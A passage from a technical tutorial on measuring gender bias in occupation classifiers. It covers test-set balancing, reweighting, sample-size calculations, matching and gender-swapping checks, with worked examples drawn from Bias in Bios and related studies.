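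These figures are for the whole dataset. The test split is a quarter of it, so equal cells there would have about 34 people each, or 1,904 in total.

### Why balance within profession may not be enough

A test set that is balanced only within each profession can make a classifier that always gives the most common answer look better than it is. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, where one task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. On a test set with as many women as men in each income group, a classifier that gave everyone the same answer was about as accurate as ordinary classifiers. It was also perfectly fair, since it treated everyone alike. Kehrenberg and colleagues switched to a test set with equal numbers of people in each combination of gender and income group, on which such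 a classifier scores 50%.

"Professor" is the most common label in Bias in Bios. A classifier that always predicted it would score 36% on the set balanced within each profession and 3.6% on equal cells. Its gender gap would be zero in every profession on both sets, because it would label every professor correctly and everyone else incorrectly. Its low accuracy on equal cells would reveal the problem, so an evaluator should never report the gap alone.

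A model can ignore a few rare professions and still have high overall accuracy. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two classifiers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and both failed to recognise anyone in two of the rarest professions. A profession in which the model finds nobody has a gender gap of zero, which lowers the average gap and makes the model seem less biased. One of these classifiers was 79.7% accurate, against 81.0% for an ordinary network. The F1 score averaged equally over professions showed a larger difference, 67.5 against 73.8.

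Equal cells are therefore better when every profession matters equally. Balance within each profession suits an evaluator who wants large professions to count for more, perhaps because most users will come from them. The choice affects the true positive rates only by chance, since each rate is the accuracy within a single cell.

### Reweighting keeps everyone

An evaluator can get the benefit of equal cells without discarding anyone, by working out the accuracy in each cell and averaging the 56 results:

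$$\text{Equal-cell accuracy} = \frac{1}{56}\sum_{y}\sum_{g}\text{TPR}_{g,y}.$$

A random subsample of a cell has, on average, the same accuracy as the whole cell. Averaging the cell accuracies therefore gives the same result, on average, as subsampling the cells to equal size, but the estimate is more precise because it uses all the data.

The 95% margin of error measures the difference in precision. If an evaluator repeated a test on many fresh samples and put this margin on either side of each result, about 95% of the ranges would include the true value. Suppose a model's actual true positive rate is 70% in every cell. Subsampling the test split to equal cells leaves 1,904 biographies, which gives a margin of 2.1 points on the model's average accuracy. Averaging the cell accuracies over the whole test split gives a margin of 0.7 points. An equal-cell test would need about 16,000 biographies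 to match that margin.

Averaging cells is the same as giving each person a weight of 1 divided by the number of people in their cell. To balance only within professions, and keep each profession's total weight unchanged, the weight is

$$w_{g,y} = \frac{1}{2\,P(G=g \mid Y=y)}.$$

Women are 90.9% of nurses, so each female nurse gets a weight of 0.55 and each male nurse 5.47. Equal-cell weights differ more, and one female rapper counts as much as 392 female professors. A single mislabelled rapper then has a large effect on the results, which is another reason to check the small cells by hand.

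Subsampling is still useful for a benchmark that other people will download, since a set that is already balanced is easier to use. A smaller set also saves money when each answer needs a human judge or an expensive model. Otherwise there is little reason to discard labelled examples.

#### What oversampling does

Oversampling the 34 female rappers in the test split to match the 318 men would repeat each woman nine or ten times. The model gives the same answer for every copy, so if it recognised 24 of the 34 women before oversampling, its recognition rate would stay at about 71%. The copies add no information about how the model treats other female rappers.

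Oversampling can, however, make the result look more certain than it is. A program that counts the copies as 318 different women would put the margin of error on the gap at about 7 points, when the real margin is 16. Anyone who oversamples has to calculate the margin from the number of different people.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, tested one classifier on the original Bias in Bios test data and on subsampled and oversampled versions. The average size of the gap in true positive rate between women and men was 8.4 points on the original, 8.5 after subsampling and 8.6 after oversampling. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. Repeating everyone in each group (one gender in one profession) equally often would have left the gaps exactly the same, so the small change after oversampling presumably comes from the random choice of whom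 to repeat. Measures that combine several groups, such as precision, can change much more.

### How many people a test needs

Write $p_f$ and $p_m$ for the true positive rates of women and men in one profession, and $n_f$ and $n_m$ for the numbers tested. The 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}+\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}.$$

The test split has about 34 female and 318 male rappers. If the model recognises 70% of each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is 16 points with all the men included and 22 points after subsampling them to 34. Discarding 284 men therefore makes the gap harder to measure, with no benefit. Even with an unlimited number of men, the margin would be 15 points because of the uncertainty about the women, so reducing it further requires more female rappers.

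The test split has enough surgeons for a reliable comparison, with about 493 women and 2,825 men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a 16.5-point gap for their simplest classifier. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

#### Planning for a gap of a given size

Before collecting data, a builder needs to know how many people it would take to detect a gap that matters. The chance of detecting a real gap is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. For equal numbers of women and men, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number needed of each gender is

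$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_f(1-p_f)+p_m(1-p_m)\bigr]}{(p_f-p_m)^2}.$$

To detect the difference between 70% and 60%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.24)}{0.01} \approx 353.$$

Halving the gap to 5 points, with rates of 70% and 65%, raises the number to about 1,370, nearly four times as many.

The same formula can be turned round to find the smallest gap that a given test would detect. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' medical risks, uses this version. With a true positive rate of about 70%, it gives:

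| People of each gender | 95% margin on the gap | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 22 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 350 | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
| 1,400 | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |

The values in the last column are always larger than the margin. If the real gap equaled the margin, the measured gap would be smaller than the margin about half the time, and the test would not detect the real gap.

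In Bias in Bios, 15 of the 28 professions have at least 353 women and 353 men in the test split, which is enough to detect the difference between 70% and 60%. Keeping everyone instead of subsampling makes that difference detectable for software engineers, composers and models too. All three professions are strongly skewed by gender, so subsampling would weaken the test where bias is most likely.

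Small groups are a common problem in other fields. None of the 78 patient groups in *KAISEN* reached the audit's target of roughly 8,000 people for detecting a 5-point difference. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The target is probably so much higher than 1,370 because only patients with the predicted condition count towards a true positive rate. Anyone building an occupational test from unsorted biographies has the same difficulty. Female surgeons are 0.5% of Bias in Bios, so finding 353 of them would require searching about 70,000 biographies.

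Equal numbers are close to ideal when the data has yet to be collected and the total number of examples is fixed. Singh and colleagues show that the best split gives more examples to the group whose results vary more, in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the group's rate. For rates of 70% and 60%, that means 48% and 52% of the examples, but for rates of 95% and 60%, the second group should get 69%. This result applies to deciding which examples to collect. It doesn't justify discarding labelled examples of men, because that doesn't add any examples of women.

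#### When a cell is very small

The formula for the margin is unreliable in small cells, especially when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If a model recognised all 34 female rappers, the formula would give a margin of zero for their true positive rate, even though 34 people are too few to prove that the model never fails.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary formula only if each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which first treats every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. The method is designed to compare how often groups get a favourable answer, but it also works for true positive rates by counting right and wrong answers instead. For 34 correct answers out of 34, the Bayesian calculation gives a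 range of about 90% to just under 100%. For the difference between 24 out of 34 and 70% of the 318 men, it gives nearly the same margin as the ordinary formula, 16 points.

Some groups are too small for any method to show that they are at a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of people get an unfavourable answer, a group whose members all get one still needs at least 35 members for the disadvantage to be statistically significant.

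Finding no significant gap in a small cell is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes it unfair. Suppose both require a true positive rate of 80%, and the model recognises 70% of 34 female rappers. The optimist's upper limit for the real rate is 83%, and the pessimist's lower limit is 57%. Because 80% lies between these limits, neither can reject their original presumption.

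Before seeing the results, an evaluator should choose whether to presume that the model is fair or unfair. Singh and colleagues suggest presuming fairness in an external audit, where a rejection would show that the model is unfair. A company testing its own product may prefer to presume unfairness, so that a pass is evidence that the model is fair.

### Repeating the draw

Subsampling adds random variation that the evaluator can easily measure. If a model recognises 70% of the 318 male rappers, its recognition rate on a random sample of 34 of them has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Two evaluators using the same data and model but different seeds would get gaps that differ by about 8 points on average. Evaluators should fix the seed in advance, because someone who tried several seeds and reported the most convenient result could make a moderate gap appear or disappear.

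Averaging over many draws removes this variation, but the average approaches the model's rate on all 318 men, which the evaluator could have calculated directly. The spread between draws is also not the margin of error, because every draw includes the same 34 women. An evaluator can estimate the margin with the bootstrap, resampling both the women and the men at their original numbers, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap each time. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the range.

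Training adds further variation. Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 samples each of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. Each sample kept the full dataset's percentages of women and men in each profession. They trained the language model DistilBERT on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the experiment with gendered words and names made uniform, training more than 200 models in all.

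The gap for surgeons usually favoured men, but in some samples of 10,000 and 20,000 it favoured women. A company with one small dataset could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which gender its model disadvantaged.

A sample of 10,000 has about 51 female surgeons, and about 15 of them are in the test set. With so few women, a 16.5-point gap would reverse sign by chance about one time in nine, even if the model never changed. The experiment varied the training and test data together, so it can't separate an unstable model from an unstable measurement, but the small test sets could explain much of what Jourdan and colleagues saw.

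They recommend training enough models to measure the variation, which is good advice for anyone comparing training methods. For small datasets, they also recommend a different measure, group parity, which varied much less. It is the difference between the share of all women whom the model calls surgeons and the share of all men. But like the distance that Kher and colleagues used, group parity isn't zero for a model that makes no mistakes. For surgeons in Bias in Bios, such a model would have a difference of 4.3 points.

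### Testing many professions at once

An evaluator who tests 28 professions at the 5% level should expect one or two significant gaps even if the model has no bias at all. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%.$$

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each profession is then tested at 0.18% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This also doubles the number of people needed to detect the difference between 70% and 60%, to about 700 of each gender. Only ten professions in the test split have that many of each, and in all ten the rarer gender makes up more than 35%. With the correction, the evaluator therefore has little power to detect bias in the skewed professions.

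It is better to choose a few professions, such as surgeons and nurses, before looking at the results, and correct only for those. The evaluator can still publish the other gaps with their margins, as leads to follow up with more data.

The root mean square of the gaps can't fall to zero on real data, because random differences in either direction become positive when squared. For an unbiased model that recognises 70% of people in every cell, chance alone would produce a root mean square of about 4 points on the full test split. With 34 people in every cell, that figure would rise to about 11 points, so an evaluator who subsampled to equal cells could mistake noise for bias. Comparing the result with that of a simulated unbiased model on the same cell counts avoids this mistake.

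### Balancing the training data

Balancing the test data changes only what an evaluator measures, whereas balancing the training data changes the model. Either can be done without the other, so a model trained on skewed data can still be tested on balanced data.

The methods are the same, but the reasons for choosing between them differ. In testing, discarding examples only widens the margin of error, whereas in training it also leaves the model less to learn from. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared several kinds of balance on Bias in Bios, always with the same type of network and the same test data:

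| Training data | Biographies | Accuracy | Root mean square gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Equal totals, subsampled | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 points |
| Balanced within profession, subsampled | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Equal cells, subsampled | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 points |
| Balanced within profession, reweighted | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 points |
| Equal cells, reweighted | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

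Equalizing the total numbers of men and women did almost nothing to reduce the gap, because the dataset was already close to balanced overall. Balancing the numbers within each profession cut the gap by about 40% but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Subsampling so that every combination of profession and gender was the same size left only 5,000 biographies, because the training data include just 88 female rappers, and accuracy collapsed.

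Some loss of accuracy is normal even with plenty of data, because relying on gender raises a model's score on skewed test data.

Reweighting within professions did poorly in this comparison, apparently because of how Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained the network. Eshuijs and colleagues used weights that are equivalent in theory and cut the gap from 16.4 points to 7.1, while accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.1%. Subsampling did worse in their experiments, with a gap of 8.4 points and an accuracy of 79.2%. Part of the gap that remained after reweighting is noise. If chance contributes about 4 points, as in the example of an unbiased model, the real gap is nearer 6.

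Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, separated the effect of balance from that of the amount of training data. They made two training sets of equal size, one balanced within each profession and one with the original skew. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.42 with the skewed set and 0.13 with the balanced one. Balance itself therefore greatly reduced the gap but did not remove it.

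#### Why a gap remains

One likely reason is that these models start from a language model that has already learned associations between gender and work from other text. Balancing a few thousand biographies doesn't undo all of these associations. Women and men may also write differently about the same job, so equal numbers might not make them equally easy to recognise.

Experiments on another dataset show that equal numbers are not always the best target. Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained models to judge whether tweets in African American English and Standard American English were happy or sad. In the original training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Subsampling the data to bring both figures down to 50% left a gap of 23.2 points between the two groups. Lowering them further, to 40%, reduced the gap to 11.8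 points. In a later study by Han, Shen and colleagues, an ordinary model was also fairer when trained at 40% than at 50%.

Balancing can also overcorrect. One of the algorithms Eshuijs and colleagues tested, a linear one, did better on the majority gender in each profession before reweighting and worse on it afterwards. On nurses, for example, the gap changed from favouring women to favouring men. A developer therefore has to check both the size and the sign of each gap after balancing.

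None of these methods can balance a profession that has no men or no women in the data. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained models on five medical professions after removing every male nurse and every female surgeon, among others. They tried five methods meant to make models fairer, including oversampling, which had no male nurses to repeat. Almost all the resulting models had an F1 score of zero on male nurses and between 15 and 49 on female surgeons. The exception was a model trained on text with neutral pronouns, titles and names, which scored above 60 on both.

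## Checking that the men's and women's examples are otherwise alike

A test set with equal numbers of female and male surgeons can still give an unfair comparison. The women may be more likely to teach, to work in a different specialism or to be at an earlier stage of their careers, and their biographies may be shorter. In photographs, more of the men may be standing in an operating theatre. If any of these differences makes the profession harder to recognise in one group, women and men will get different scores even from a classifier that ignores gender.

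Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of surgeons whose biographies describe operations and 50% of those whose biographies are mostly about teaching, whatever the surgeon's gender. The test set has 100 women and 100 men. Of these, 80 of the men's biographies and 50 of the women's describe operations, and the rest are mostly about teaching. The classifier then recognises 82% of the men (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) and 70% of the women, a gap of −12 points. Subsampling would not remove this gap, because a random draw leaves the mix of biographies in each group about the same.

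The gap still matters to the women, who are less likely to appear in a recruiter's search. But hiding pronouns from this classifier would not narrow it. The developer needs to make the classifier better at recognising surgeons who teach.

### Predicting gender from scrubbed biographies

One way to check whether the women's and men's examples are alike is to see if a classifier can tell them apart. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with scrubbed biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 professions. A classifier based on which words occur identified the person's gender 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

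The check requires equal numbers of men and women in each profession, because otherwise profession alone can help predict gender. In the full dataset, someone who always guessed the more common gender in a person's profession would be right about 63% of the time, based on the counts in Eshuijs and colleagues.

If the scrubbed texts of women and men in a profession were alike, nothing could predict gender from them better than chance, and no classifier reading them could have a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove this from the definitions, and a small extension shows how large a gap the differences allow. Take a classifier that recognises 70% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, and use its answers to guess gender: "man" if it answers "surgeon", "woman" if it doesn't. With equal numbers, the guess is right for 70% of the men and 40% of the women, or 55% overall. In general,

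$$\text{accuracy in guessing gender} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{Gap}_y|.$$

A gap of 10 points therefore requires gender to be predictable from the texts with at least 55% accuracy. The 68.2% accuracy on the biographies means they differ enough to allow an average gap of 36 points, or more if a better gender classifier exists.

The result does not identify these differences, or prove that an occupation classifier uses them or that they cause its gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may have different specialisms or may present themselves differently. Some of the 68.2% has a simpler explanation. Scrubbing had left "husband", "mother" and "female" in the text, and these were among the words that most influenced the network.

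In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) tried to separate job-related vocabulary from the rest. With women and men weighted equally within each profession, they could identify gender from biographies 68% of the time. Then, for each profession, they removed every word that was significantly more common there than in other professions, making the comparison separately for women and men. "Computer", for example, is slightly more typical of men's biographies, but it is also good evidence that someone is a software engineer. About 40% of the vocabulary remained, and accuracy fell only to 61% on average. Differences in the work itself are therefore unlikely to fully explain why women's and men's biographies differ.

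Gender can be predictable even when the careers are identical. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seekers' profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple classifier still identified the gender of the original name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The main clue was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered "Fachmann" instead.

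Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover gender is not direct evidence of discrimination. Their experiment also points to a risk in filling small cells with synthetic biographies. A language model given the person's gender may add differences that no real career explains. It is safer to generate the text without a gender and insert the pronouns afterwards.

### Objects and backgrounds in photographs

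Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, ran a similar check on four collections of photographs: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They sampled equal numbers of women and men from each, then reduced every photograph to one kind of information. For objects, they kept only a list of the things that a detection program found in the picture. For backgrounds, they blacked out the person. For colour, they shrank the picture to an 8-by-8 grid, and for lighting they used a similar grid of averaged values. They trained classifiers to predict gender from what was left:

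| Collection | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

A list of objects was enough to identify gender about three times out of four. But Hirota and colleagues equalised the numbers of women and men overall, not within each profession, so some of this accuracy may reflect women and men doing different jobs. Someone testing photographs of nurses would have to repeat the check on nurses alone.

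Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs to see whether models' bias scores changed. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, covered 10% to 30% of the objects or blurred the background. People shown a sample of the altered photographs still agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time.

For models that answer questions about images, the bias score was the share of men who got a "yes" minus the share of women, on questions such as whether the person would be better suited to be a teacher. Changing the brightness changed these scores by less than 10% of their original value. Covering a tenth of the objects changed them by up to 49%, and even the lightest blurring of the background changed them by up to 175%. For CLIP models, which match images to captions, the score was based on the gender balance of the pictures retrieved for a caption such as "A photo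 of a doctor". Covering a tenth of the objects changed it by up to 22%, and light blurring changed it by up to 43%.

The largest percentage changes come from very small scores. Light blurring changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, one of the question-answering models, by 166% on COCO-gender, but only from −1.1 to −3.0 points. No alteration moved any question-answering model's score by more than 2.1 points. The study also reports that Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased on FACET when objects were covered. The original order meant little, because Qwen2-VL had started only 0.03 points ahead of the next model.

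These results show that a difference of a point or two between models on such a benchmark may come from the backgrounds of the photographs. The scores on the altered photographs aren't necessarily more accurate than the original scores, because a blurred photograph isn't a neutral standard either.

Hirota and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such alterations, but the sensitivity should be in points. In their example, they prefer a model with a score of 5 points and a sensitivity of 10% to one with 3 points and 50%. A 50% rise would take the second model's score only to 4.5 points, still below the first model's 5.

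### Matching and weighting

If the evaluator can measure how the women's and men's examples differ, the most direct remedy is to compare women with similar men. Field, Park and colleagues (2021) did this for articles about living people in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*. They matched each woman with the man whose Wikipedia categories were most similar to hers, giving more weight to rare categories, so sharing "American short story writers" counted for much more than sharing "Living people". They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

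The usual test of a match is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{female}} - \bar{x}_{\text{male}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Evaluators often accept values up to 0.1 or 0.25 in either direction. In the invented test set, 50% of the women's biographies and 80% of the men's describe operations, which gives −0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about −0.66, far outside both limits.

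Matching can change a conclusion. Before matching, Wikipedia articles about African Americans averaged 902 words and the comparison articles 711. After matching, the averages were 943 and 959, and the difference was not statistically significant. For women and men, matching removed sports terms from the words most typical of men's articles, but women's articles were still shorter, averaging 669 words compared with 792 for the matched men. People who build test sets from Wikipedia biographies should therefore check length even after matching by career.

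Matching also discards people. In the invented test set, 50 women have biographies about teaching but only 20 men do, so at most 70 of the 100 women can have a partner. Weighting keeps everyone. Each man with a teaching biography counts 2.5 times and each of the other men 0.625 times, which gives the men the same mix as the women. Write $v$ for the kind of biography. The adjusted gap is

$$\text{Gap}_{y}^{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{female}, y)\,\bigl(\text{TPR}_{\text{female},y,v} - \text{TPR}_{\text{male},y,v}\bigr).$$

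The first classifier's adjusted gap is zero because it is equally accurate for women and men with the same kind of biography. Suppose a second classifier does as well as the first on men but recognises only 80% of the women who describe operations and 40% of those who mostly teach. Its ordinary gap is 60 − 82, or −22 points, and its adjusted gap is −10. The other 12 points come from the different mix of biographies among women and men.

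Weighting has a drawback too. The margin of error grows because the 20 men who teach now supply half of the men's result. Neither method can correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

### Scrubbing

Scrubbing is easier, because it needs no information about people's careers. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But it removes only the most obvious signs of gender, and their network gave more weight to the word "women" after scrubbing than before.

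An evaluator could delete more words. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tried this in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, using 709,000 résumés from IT firms. Deleting the words that best predicted gender removed much of the gender information, but deleting too many made the screening algorithm trained on the résumés perform worse. Some of those words presumably also described people's work, as "computer" does for software engineers.

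A test on scrubbed text will also miss a model's direct reaction to "she", so the test texts should be in the same form as the texts the finished system will receive. If it will read ordinary biographies, the test should use them too, because a model can react to "she" even after training on scrubbed text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave ordinary biographies to a network trained on scrubbed ones, it paid more attention to "she" than the network trained on the full text did. Its word representations came from other text, so they could already have encoded the word's meaning.

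### Swapping gender words

Swapping the gender in real biographies creates matched pairs like those in the benchmarks and résumé tests. Both versions have the same specialism, seniority and length, so these can't explain a difference in results between them.

When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words and removed first names, 5.5% of the simplest classifier's predictions changed. The figure was 12.2% for a classifier that averaged word embeddings (numerical representations of words' meanings) and 4.6% for the neural network. Removing the names may have caused some of these changes, because the original versions still included them.

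These percentages show only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. To test that, everything else that goes with gender would also have to change, perhaps including the person's specialism and way of writing. A classifier can pass a swapping test and still miss many female surgeons because of what else their biographies contain. Swapping can also produce odd texts, such as a biography of a man who graduated from a women's college, and the oddness may affect the model's prediction.

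The percentage of changed predictions also needs a baseline, because language models often change their answers when anything in a text changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

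Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each swap with a rewording that changes about as many words. They also test whether the swaps have a consistent direction. If swaps to "he" consistently raise the probability of "surgeon" and swaps to "she" lower it, general sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation, because it should produce both increases and decreases for each kind of swap. On Bias in Bios, they detected a small but clearly significant effect of gender.

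A language model can change the gender in a text more thoroughly than swapping a list of pronouns can. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus to do this in biographies of attorneys and paralegals. It tested six open language models trained on data in which gender predicted the profession 95% of the time, and the test data reversed that association. Models trained on the labels alone ranked an attorney and a paralegal correctly only 38% of the time. Averaging each model's predictions over the male and female versions raised this to 94.5%, the same as training on balanced data. For models without this training, averaging raised the figure only from 76% to 79%, so explicit signs of gender explain few of their errors.

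### When adjusting hides the bias

The first invented classifier had a gap of −12 points and an adjusted gap of zero. Whether the adjusted gap is evidence that the classifier is unbiased depends on why it does badly on surgeons who teach. Their biographies may be hard to distinguish from professors'. Or the classifier may have seen too few such biographies in training, in which case a better-trained one would correctly label the women in this group as surgeons.

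Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that weighted comparisons in general can't separate errors due to a poorly fitted model from those that even the best possible model would make. In the extreme case, an evaluator adjusts for the whole text. A classifier that reads only scrubbed text will then have an adjusted gap of zero however bad it is, because it must give identical texts identical answers.

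Pfohl and colleagues also show that when groups differ, even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across them, so an unadjusted gap doesn't prove that a model is badly made. They recommend using adjusted and unadjusted results together, and deciding what to adjust for based on how the data arose.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe how a comparison can mislead if it leaves out a relevant factor or adjusts for an irrelevant one. Specialism is usually relevant to recognising a surgeon, but whether the biography mentions children is not, and adjusting for it could hide a penalty that falls mostly on mothers.

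Writing style is a harder case because matching women and men on it would hide any bias the classifier has towards a more masculine or feminine style. Cheng and colleagues studied classifiers whose gender gaps they had removed by setting different thresholds for women and men. In male-dominated professions, women whose biographies read more like men's still tended to get higher scores than other women. When the researchers measured style only by words irrelevant to the job, this pattern persisted for a classifier using word embeddings but disappeared for one using BERT, a more capable language model.

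Jung and colleagues' remedy is to adjust only for an estimate of what matters to the decision, which they demonstrate on 2.2 million police stops in New York. For biographies, an evaluator could ask several people to name the profession from the scrubbed text, then compare women and men whose biographies those people found equally easy. If people recognise most of the teaching surgeons and the classifier doesn't, the classifier missed evidence that was in the text.

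### A short list of checks

- Compare the women's and men's examples within each profession on length, specialism, seniority and, for photographs, setting. Investigate standardised differences above 0.1.
- Train a classifier to predict gender from scrubbed examples in equal cells, and look at which words or objects it uses.
- Swap the gender words, and compare the effect with that of a rewording of similar size.
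- For photographs, blur the backgrounds and cover some objects, and report the change in the gap in points.
- Publish the ordinary gap beside any adjusted one, with the reason for each adjustment and the number of people without a match.
- Have people read some of the examples that the model got wrong, to see whether the text or picture contained enough evidence.

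## Which measures of bias change when the test set is balanced

Balancing the numbers of women and men in a test set barely changes some measures of bias but reverses the sign of others. Orgad and Belinkov showed this by training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the ordinary, skewed training data from Bias in Bios. They then scored the same classifier on the original test set, a subsampled version and an oversampled version. Both altered versions had as many women as men in each profession.

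### One classifier, nine measures

Six of the nine measures summarise gaps between women and men in true positive rate, false positive rate or precision. The false positive rate is the share of people outside a profession whom the model wrongly assigns to it. For each kind of gap, Orgad and Belinkov calculated a sum and a correlation. The sum adds up the absolute gaps over all 28 professions. The correlation, also used by De-Arteaga and colleagues, is between each profession's gap and its share of women. These shares must come from the data before balancing, because afterwards every profession is 50% women.

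The other three measures (independence, separation and sufficiency) compare whole distributions of answers.

| Measure | Original | Subsampled | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| False positive rate gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| False positive rate gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
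| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.89 | −0.80 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 3.69 | 2.59 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 9.15 | 0.74 |

None of the changes in the first four rows is statistically significant. The published table marks every change in the last five rows as significant except the change in the precision correlation from 0.71 to −0.80. The missing mark is probably an oversight, since that change is nearly as large as the one to −0.89.

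### True and false positive rates

A true positive rate comes from a single cell, so balancing changes it only by chance. A false positive rate combines many cells:

$$\text{FPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\; Y \neq y).$$

A profession's false positive rate for one gender averages over the 27 other professions, weighted by how many people of that gender are in each, and balancing changes those weights. Suppose a classifier gives the label "physician" to 20% of surgeons and 1% of everyone else who isn't a physician, whatever their gender. In the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues, surgeons are 5.8% of the men who aren't physicians but only 1.2% of the women. The false positive rate is therefore 2.1% for men and 1.2% for women, although the classifier treats men and women in the same profession alike. Balancing within each profession makes both rates 1.3%.

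Such shifts evidently had little effect on the totals for the RoBERTa classifier. Its sum of 0.08 is an average gap of about 0.3 percentage points per profession. A false positive rate gap always looks small when a profession is a small part of the data. The test split contains roughly 45,700 women, so 0.3 points is about 130 women in an average profession, nearly four times the number of female rappers.

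In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) found the same division between measures without using any particular classifier. They generated all 553 million possible sets of results for 56 people divided into two groups and two classes, and examined how the measures were distributed. Changing the relative size of the groups altered the distribution of the precision gap but not those of the gaps in true and false positive rates, except that very small groups often left the latter two gaps undefined. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that treating every set of results as equally likely is unrealistic, but the finding fits the measures' definitions.

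They also trained six kinds of classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using samples that ranged from 1% to 99% women. This time all the measures, including precision, changed little. The likely reason is that they kept the share of women the same among high and low earners, so half of each gender always had high earnings. Precision depends on this mix of real labels within each gender. Equalising the total numbers of women and men would therefore have little effect on a precision gap if each gender's mix of professions stayed the same, whereas balancing within professions changes that mix.

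### Why the precision gap changes sign

A hypothetical test set has 910 female nurses, 90 male nurses, and 500 physicians of each gender. A model correctly labels 95% of the female nurses and 75% of the male ones. It also mislabels 10% of the female physicians and 2% of the male ones as nurses.

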